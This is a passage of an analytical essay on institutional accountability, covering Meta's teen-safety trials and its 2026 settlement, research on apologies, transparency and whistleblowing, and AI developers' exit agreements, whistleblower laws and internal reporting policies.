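The *Journal*'s 2021 reports on Haugen's documents prompted a group of state attorneys general to investigate Meta, and 29 states sued the company in 2023. Thousands of families and school districts also sued, and their lawyers obtained far more of the company's files than Haugen had taken.

Several of those files became public in November 2025. Court filings described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing it. One employee compared staying silent to what tobacco companies did when they knew cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. That could well be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have run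 a better study if it had wanted the answer.

Juries began to decide cases in March 2026. One in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Another, in Los Angeles, ordered Meta and YouTube to pay a single plaintiff $6 million. In May, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district weeks before trial. The company said in a statement that it remained focused on protections such as Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts it introduced for teenagers in 2024 (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026).

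The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety. A week later, the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck he had helped write on the company's approach to regulation. One slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The design director said he did not remember writing it.

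Meta settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg had testified. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put the sum at $17 billion, while other reports range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, mostly because they count different sets of claims. Meta is guaranteed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), and will pay about $5 billion more only if rivals adopt similar protections. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted that they would, since they were not parties to the case. Each year, the guaranteed payments come to roughly 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta denied liability and said it was building on its longstanding efforts to support teenagers.

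The changes to the product may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Meta may not show them counts of likes or offer them cosmetic surgery filters, and must block notifications during school hours.
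- It must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- An independent auditor will have broad access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general.
- A court injunction forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features.

Gonzalez Rogers worried about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them, but she entered the judgment the same day. The judgment makes the settlement a binding reform, unlike Teen Accounts and most of Meta's earlier promises.

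James Steyer, head of the campaign group Common Sense Media, called the deal "social media's Big Tobacco moment" in the group's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026). Florida did not join, and its attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*, 2026). The Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the deal leaves Meta's business model alone. It argues that Meta profits from holding young people's attention because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. That incentive does remain, although a two-hour limit reduces the attention Meta can sell.

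The comparison with tobacco fails in one important way, because the tobacco companies had to open their files to the public and California's list of terms includes no similar archive. More of Meta's documents may still come out, since the school districts' and families' cases continue and the next federal trial is due in February 2027.

### Stopping the harm or stopping the record

Meta has added many protections for teenagers since 2021, and its lawyers seem to have become much more careful about research. If both are true, the company learned from exposure to reduce harm and also to avoid documenting it. Fewer damaging documents would not show which lesson it learned better, because the company would produce fewer of them if it did less harm or if it stopped researching it.

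The 2023 slide counts slightly in Meta's favour here, because staff who had fully learned not to write things down would not have put that sentence in a presentation two years after Haugen's disclosures. But Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege when she approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

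Asking teenagers directly would give better evidence. In a 2021 survey by Béjar and his colleagues, about 13 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. He emailed the results to Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified. If somebody outside Meta asked a similar sample the same questions every year, a falling share would suggest that the harm was shrinking. If the share held steady while Meta did fewer internal studies of the subject, that would suggest the company had mainly stopped recording the harm.

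Meta could also be made to register each safety study before it starts, as drug companies do with clinical trials, so that there would be a record of any study it abandoned. The number of studies that lawyers reviewed, changed or stopped each year since 2018 would be just as informative, and an auditor could count them without publishing confidential advice.

No such series is public. The nearest thing is a test from September 2025, in which Béjar, academic researchers and child-safety groups tried 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged 30 to be ineffective or no longer available and found that only 8 worked as Meta described. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and how parents and teenagers use them. The testers were critics of the company, and a feature that fails a determined tester can still help an ordinary teenager. Even so, the evidence that Meta learned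 to guard its records is currently stronger than the evidence that Instagram became safer. The settlement auditor's findings could change that if the attorneys general publish them.

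## Research since 2000 on apologies, openness and whistleblowing

Meta has answered disclosures with apologies, denials and new policies, but nobody can test how the public would have reacted to a different answer. Psychologists can run a similar test on a small scale by telling randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed, and they mostly measure trust. Economists and accounting researchers can't assign scandals at random, so they study how firms behaved when a rule or a new law affected some of them but not similar ones.

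### Apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for an accounting job. The recruiter said the applicant's last employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's gains. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and the other half heard that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

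Whether an apology or a denial worked better depended on the accusation. When she was accused of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 5.3 out of 7 after an apology and 4.3 after a denial. When she was accused of deliberate cheating, the ratings were 2.7 after an apology and 4.4 after a denial. In a separate group of students, the accusation of cheating had cut her rating from 5.1 to 2.1 before she responded, so apologizing recovered very little. Even the denial achieved only what Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, would call partial repair, in which trust rises from its low point but doesn't return to its old level.

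Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge character. Most people think a competent accountant can make an occasional mistake, so they don't take one error as strong evidence of incompetence. But they think an honest accountant never cheats, so they take a single admitted fraud as proof of dishonesty. Later good behaviour does little to change that judgment, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

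A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accounting board that found the applicant innocent or guilty. These are the average ratings out of 7 when the board found her guilty:

| Accusation | Her earlier response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the rules | Apology | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Ignorance of the rules | Denial | 2.6 | 2.9 |
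| Deliberate cheating | Apology | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Deliberate cheating | Denial | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Kim and colleagues were troubled that students barely penalised a cheat for lying about it. Her integrity rating was about the same whether or not she lied, and most of their other measures showed the same pattern. But the false denial lowered her hiring rating by more than a point, and hiring was the closest thing in the experiment to a real decision. Students also heavily penalised lying about an honest mistake, because it made her look as dishonest as a deliberate cheat.

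These figures are fairly rough because each is based on about 55 students, and about a quarter of all participants got at least one question about the basic facts wrong. The board's ruling also used the word "malfeasance" in every guilty version, which is a poor description of an honest mistake.

### Why institutions call it a mistake

The tax return was the same in every version, and only the explanation changed. Among applicants who apologised and turned out to be guilty, those who pleaded ignorance were rated two points higher on integrity. An institution that expects the facts to come out therefore has a good reason to admit what it did but dispute why it did it. Outsiders also find the motive much harder to check than the act, and they usually need internal documents to check it.

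In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He said it did not, or "not wittingly". After Snowden's disclosures that June, Clapper told NBC he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, which implies that he chose it deliberately. Later that month he wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the answer had been "clearly erroneous" and said he had misunderstood the question, which the senator's office had sent him a day in advance. He kept his job until January 2017.

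Pleading incompetence can lower people's opinion of the offender's ability, though. Students rated the guilty and apologetic applicant's competence at 4.3 if she had been ignorant and 5.8 if she had cheated, and they were about equally willing to hire her in either case. A nuclear operator might gain very little from convincing its neighbours that it was careless rather than dishonest. The label also affects the remedy, because mistakes call for training and better procedures, which managers can supply themselves, whereas dishonesty is a reason to replace the managers or put an outside overseer above them.

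### Later tests

The result for mistakes held in a recent study by Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*. They recruited 204 Swiss employees and published their hypotheses and planned sample size in advance. This time the applicant had emailed sensitive information to a whole department. Participants rated her trustworthiness 5.3 out of 7 after an apology and 4.6 after a denial, a moderately large difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Good news about her volunteer work raised her ratings in both groups, but the gap remained. In the denial version she also blamed her supervisor's instructions, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of people who shift blame.

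The most relevant follow-up on breaches of integrity studied a company instead of a job applicant. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students in Sweden invented newspaper articles about an energy firm accused of bribing foreign officials. When the evidence was weak, students rated the firm's integrity at 3.6 after a denial and 2.4 after an apology. Other students read about hidden-camera footage of an executive paying a bribe. The researchers expected an apology to work better in that case, but students still rated the firm's integrity higher after a denial (3.2) than after an apology (2.4). However, these students were no more willing to rely on the firm after a denial than after an apology.

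All of those ratings are below the middle of the scale, so denial limited the damage but didn't make anyone trust the firm much. The students thought the footage was strong but not conclusive evidence, and Fuoli and colleagues stress that they measured only first reactions. Intelligence agencies often neither confirm nor deny an accusation, which seems to work badly. *Denial and Empathy* cites earlier research in which that response, like an apology, was a poor answer to doubts about integrity.

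### Trust after deception

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured trust by whether people passed money to a partner. In the experiment, 262 students each played seven rounds of a game with a partner whose moves the researchers had secretly scripted. In each round the student could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before the first two rounds, half the students also received notes from the partner falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, students received an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, both or neither.

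A promise raised the share of students who passed the money in the third round by 58 percentage points among those who had not received the false notes, but by only about 7 points among those who had. The apology had no significant effect in either group. By the sixth round, undeceived students who had heard nothing from their partner had almost caught up with those who had received a promise, because they had seen the partner play fairly. Students whose partner had lied, and who heard nothing more, were still 36 points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round than those whose partner had been greedy without lying.

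Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". This goes beyond their evidence, since they observed only a few rounds of fair play and estimated the long-run effect from a statistical model. The apology they tested also included no explanation or offer to repay the money. But the experiment separates the effects of the lie and the loss, which usually occur together in real scandals, and suggests that the lie does more lasting damage.

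The experiment's design made trust easier to recover than it would be with a secretive institution. After every round, the students learned what their partner would have returned, even if they had kept their money. A wary student could watch the partner behave well without risking anything, whereas someone who distrusts an intelligence agency usually can't see what it does next. The students also seem to have trusted the partner partly because it had a reason to keep their trust for future rounds, since fewer students passed the money when the researchers announced the last round.

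Schweitzer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) in which binding contracts could hinder the growth of trust, because people credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. Similarly, people who see an institution behave well under a court order may come to trust the court more but not the institution, and they may be right. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) argues that voluntary efforts such as compensation and structural change can persuade victims that the cause of the harm is unlikely to recur. If so, an institution may get more credit for a reform if it remains free to cancel it.

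### Revealing the bad news first

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors judged a defendant more leniently when the defence did this. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested the tactic on a company in crisis. Readers thought the company more credible and the crisis less severe when the company broke the news itself.

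The benefit shrinks when people notice the tactic. In a 2016 experiment, *Weathering the crisis*, Lee found that stealing thunder worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. In a courtroom experiment by Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), it stopped working once the opposing lawyer told jurors what the defence was doing. Journalists, rivals and campaigners can likewise point out the tactic when an institution uses it. Szanton and colleagues (2025) note that public apologies also invite doubts about motive. They cite research on apologies for sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement, in which even the best apologies got slightly negative ratings.

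Lee also found that the tactic worked better on people already attached to the brand, and that it did not make the crisis seem less serious. The tactic probably helps least when an institution has a history of scandal and few admirers. There is little evidence from real crises. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared only six pairs of cases and concluded that the effect may vary between cultures. Real cases are also hard to compare fairly, because institutions choose which failures to announce and may choose the more forgivable ones.

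Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. *How to tell the crisis* describes long-standing tension between communications staff, who urge quick and full disclosure, and lawyers, who worry about how a court might use it. In the experiments, a confession can harm only a company's reputation. In practice, a company that confesses can also lose a lawsuit, and the goodwill it gains seems too small to make up for that.

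### Openness and trust in government

Aftergood complained in 2018 that no data connected intelligence agencies' transparency with public trust. The closest experimental evidence comes from more ordinary parts of government. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and a similar series in South Korea. The experiments varied how much participants learned about a public body's work, then measured how much they trusted it. Because participants were assigned at random, differences in trust should have come from the information rather than from earlier opinions. The effects were small and sometimes negative, and the negative effects were much stronger in South Korea.

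One likely reason is that people imagine government to be tidier than it is, and are disappointed when they see the arguments and compromises behind a decision. That need not count against openness, since people who trusted a council because they had never seen it at work were trusting a false picture of it. In a later experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014) found that the effect also depended on what people already knew and how much they trusted government in general.

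*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2022) reports a more favourable result. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 49 studies and found a small to medium positive correlation between transparency and trust. But many such studies are surveys that ask the same people whether their government is open and whether they trust it, and someone who likes the government will tend to say yes to both. The experiments are better evidence of cause, though they usually show people information only once, so they can't rule out a slow benefit from years of openness.

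### Publicity, whistleblowers and conduct

Openness has a much clearer effect on conduct. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $39,000 fine is probably much like one with a $41,000 fine, but only the second got a press release. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations than those near a workplace fined just below the cutoff, and their workers had fewer injuries.

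Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react. The effect may differ in size for much larger or smaller fines. The press releases depended on inspections, because OSHA could publicise only what its inspectors had found. Most of the measured benefit was at neighbouring firms, so the study is better evidence that exposure deters others than that it reforms the institution exposed.

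In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (2017), Jaron Wilde studied firms whose employees had complained to OSHA that they were punished for reporting financial wrongdoing. He compared how these firms changed after the complaint with how similar firms changed over the same years, to remove the effect of general trends such as stricter accounting rules. The firms with complaints showed fewer signs of misreporting afterwards and avoided tax less aggressively, and the improvement lasted at least two years.

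The comparison is weaker than Johnson's because employees don't complain at random. They tend to speak up when conduct is at its worst, and conduct would often improve somewhat anyway. Two years may also be too short to show what happens once attention fades, as it does in Loch Johnson's scandal cycle.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, avoided the first problem by studying the threat of whistleblowing. In 2010 Congress offered cash rewards for reporting securities fraud. Some firms already faced similar state laws because state pension funds had invested in them, so the new law changed less for them. Compared with those firms, firms newly subject to such a law became 12 to 22 per cent less likely to commit accounting fraud. Evidently, conduct can improve without a scandal if managers believe insiders might talk.

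Most whistleblowers go to their managers first. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch obtained records of well over a million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for American firms. Firms with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In a 2018 summary of the research, they estimated that a firm whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20 per cent less in settlements over three years.

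The researchers allowed for differences such as size and industry, but neither a rule nor random assignment determined which firms got more reports. A firm whose managers listen may receive more complaints and also break fewer laws, in which case installing a hotline elsewhere would achieve little. The finding is still useful to outsiders judging an institution, because staff at a company that reports almost no internal complaints may be afraid to complain or may have given up trying.

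### Comparing experiments with the historical cases

The experimental and historical evidence on deception is fairly consistent. Tobacco companies and Catholic bishops lost trust both for the harm and for concealing it. We can't separate the two causes in the case histories, but the money game suggests that the lies alone could have done lasting damage.

They disagree more about denial. Denial worked well in experiments that ended within an hour or two, and it served the tobacco industry for decades. But Judge Kessler then treated the industry's false statements as fraud, and much of the evidence came from the companies' own files. The students in these experiments could not subpoena the applicant's emails or sue her. The research therefore probably understates how much a false denial can hurt an institution when documents survive and courts can obtain them, but it may be about right when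 the files stay secret.

The FBI's experience also contradicts the hopeful finding that steady good conduct restores trust, since its searches for Americans fell steeply and trust in it did not visibly rise. After every round, the students in the money game had to read what their partner had done, whereas hardly anyone reads a surveillance report. Unlike the FBI, an invented energy company also has no partisan enemies or allies.

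A student reading a vignette, or short invented case, also differs from a real public in having no history with the applicant or the firm, suffering no harm from either and hearing one statement at a time. Kim and colleagues deliberately studied new relationships, whereas a parishioner may have known a diocese for forty years. This difference may matter, because they cite an earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after a short acquaintance but worse after a long one.

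Institutions can also respond in ways that a job applicant cannot. A new director can admit a predecessor's dishonesty without admitting any of their own, which might make an apology far more effective than it was in these experiments. Kim and colleagues suggested in 2004 testing other responses open only to organisations, such as dismissing staff or creating oversight committees. To test these properly, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years after a real scandal and record what they believed and what the institution did.

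## 2024 to mid-2026: AI companies and their employees' warnings

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been threatening to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement itself was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who kept quiet about OpenAI had no complaints or was not free to make any.

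### How the exit agreements worked

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, and one person's vested equity could be worth millions. The agreements put that money at risk in four steps:

1. OpenAI sent the departing employee a long set of termination documents. In two cases that Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days.
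2. If the employee refused to sign, OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity or block its sale. Staff could sell only on the occasions when the company allowed it.
3. An employee who signed promised for life not to disparage OpenAI, and to keep the agreement itself confidential.
4. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements. Some of those listed had gone on to test AI models for safety or advise governments. The estimate is rough because the list was incomplete and several people on it replied that they had never signed.

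It is also unclear how much criticism the non-disparagement agreements prevented. One signer, who later worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. In this person's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing a company's goodwill did more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements cover whatever an employee learns inside the company, so dropping the non-disparagement clause only frees people to comment on what is already public.

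Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

### The apology and the releases

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the story appeared. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, people who apologised and claimed ignorance regained far more trust than those who apologised and admitted intent.

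Within days Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI this power over equity, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about the clause, though it doesn't prove that he had read it, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers give them. In 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov made the statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked for Anthropic, a rival.

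On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was also releasing most of them from their promise not to disparage the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". According to NDTV, OpenAI kept that exception when it wrote to five senators that summer. Mutual agreements also stop the company from criticising the employee. They are probably most common among senior people who could negotiate the terms of their departure and may know the most.

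Some release emails said that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others lifted only the ban on disparagement. One former employee realised that the secrecy clause still applied, and had to ask OpenAI for permission to say publicly that the company had released them. The METR signer pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was uncertain. Still, Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, said she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received a release, apart from people with mutual agreements.

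Anthropic had used similar terms in some of its agreements but renounced them in July 2024. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based non-profit, the company promised not to enforce existing terms against employees who raised safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. They asked companies to accept four principles:

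- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- Staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Staff may raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

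The last request was the most demanding, because it would let employees decide when a company's channels for raising concerns had failed. The signers accepted that employees should first use those channels, if the company had set up adequate ones, to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

The letter contained no specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo's claim that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of specifics. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the employees had nothing worse to report.

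On 1 July anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about their formal complaint. They asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to the authorities, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements*. The whistleblowers were worried about dangerous technology, but the rule they could invoke is meant to protect investors. It bars companies from using contracts to stop people reporting securities violations.

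Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and asked Altman how many times employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to any government agency (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Outsiders could not check this until October, when OpenAI published the policy.

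### Dangers that break no law

The open letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses California, where most of the leading American developers are based, as an example. State law there protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within the company. But suppose a company's tests show that users can easily trick its new model into helping them make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If that breaks no law, the statute doesn't protect an employee who reports it.

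Contracts and trade-secret law widen the gap. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. Although a judge might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, few employees want to be the test case. A federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

Illinois has closed this gap by protecting any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

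### California's SB 53

California addressed the problem for AI in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

**Who is covered.** The new protection is for employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

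They can report a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

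The act protects employees' disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to address the problem, but not disclosures to journalists.

An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue. If the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Separately, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk, hides a serious incident or breaks its own published safety framework. These penalties are limited to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue.

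Late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection, a change Winshell (2025) objected to in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The bill as first introduced would have protected both employees and contractors, whether or not they worked on safety. It also set a higher threshold for harm, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so not all the changes weakened the bill.

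"Illusion" is too strong, because an engineer outside the safety team who finds that the company has lied about its tests still has some protection. SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and an older California statute protects any employee who reports an illegal act. The amendments do the most harm when the danger is legal and the person who notices it is a contractor or an employee outside the safety team.

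### Europe, Washington and the lobbyists

European law covers more people. Former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers can all qualify for protection, and since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Reports must still concern a breach of law, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a grave danger will often be a breach too. EU law can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, which lists reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

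Grassley and six other US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers made to officials or within the company, and that no contract could waive this right. Like SB 53, it would not cover leaks to the media. Congress had not passed the bill by late January 2026, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

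OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers have lobbied against bills protecting whistleblowers, arguing that such laws might lead to the disclosure of trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial industry resistance to the federal bill in June 2025. The companies' argument has some merit when a law protects public disclosure, since a rival could hire an employee and present the stolen secrets as a warning. It is much weaker when a law protects confidential reports to a government office, the only reports outside the company that the California law and the federal bill would protect.

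### Two published policies

OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous hotline to April 2024, the month before the Vox story made the exit agreements public, so the hotline cannot have been a response to that story. OpenAI's written *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) came out that October, after the scandal, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of it was publicity. The policy had the same gap as the law, because it listed AI safety only under "violations of laws, regulation, or company policies".

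Most companies published no whistleblowing policy. AIWI began asking them for their policies in July 2025, and The Information reported that one company replied with a cease-and-desist letter. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight developers and gave three of them zero on whether they tell staff about their right to report to outside authorities.

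Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. The table compares OpenAI's new policy with AIWI's description of Anthropic's.

| Clause | Anthropic, December 2025 | OpenAI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other misconduct | Misconduct of any kind and, separately, any good-faith concern about AI safety |
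| Who can report | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees, contractors and others who provide services |
| Who receives a safety report | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer | The compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through an outside supplier's system | Yes, with two-way messages |
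| Checks on the system | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews | None promised |

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised Anthropic as the first to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is generous, since SB 53 took effect two weeks later and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, though not to publish a policy about it. Anthropic's promise to review the system may be more valuable, because outsiders could learn how it works in practice if the company published the results.

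OpenAI's policy covers far more. Its definition of a safety concern includes lawful dangers, such as "insufficient mitigations for known misuse", so the policy as written closes the gap criticized in the open letter. But it treats safety concerns differently from misconduct (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. A safety concern gets a review that is "not considered a formal investigation" and has no deadline. The review is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. An employee who believes that the right people are knowingly taking a dangerous risk could therefore be told that the process worked.

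Under OpenAI's policy, staff are always free to go to the authorities without telling the company first. The policy also lists media leaks as misconduct, so OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle of the open letter. An appendix acknowledges that the EU gives limited protection to people who go public.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI developers and judged that it at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the text. The review also found that the policy did not commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates for the whistleblower and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but employees would not learn about them from the policy.

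Reporting internally also carries some risk. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different populations. If they described the same one, reporting internally first would go with roughly six times the risk of retaliation, but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher risk makes sense because managers can only punish people they know about. Anonymous reporting helps, though on a small team the details of a complaint may identify its author.

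### A disputed dismissal

Also in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a vice-president who led its product policy team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. According to the newspaper, OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She said the accusation was completely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

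Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is true without the personnel records. The order of events is weak evidence, since someone who criticises a product can also commit misconduct. SB 53 would probably not have protected her objections, because exposing teenagers to sexual content does not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own policy covers such concerns and forbids retaliation for them, but OpenAI decides whether it has complied.

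### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's framework

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy's commitments as conditional. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company promised to add matching safeguards or, if it could not, to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

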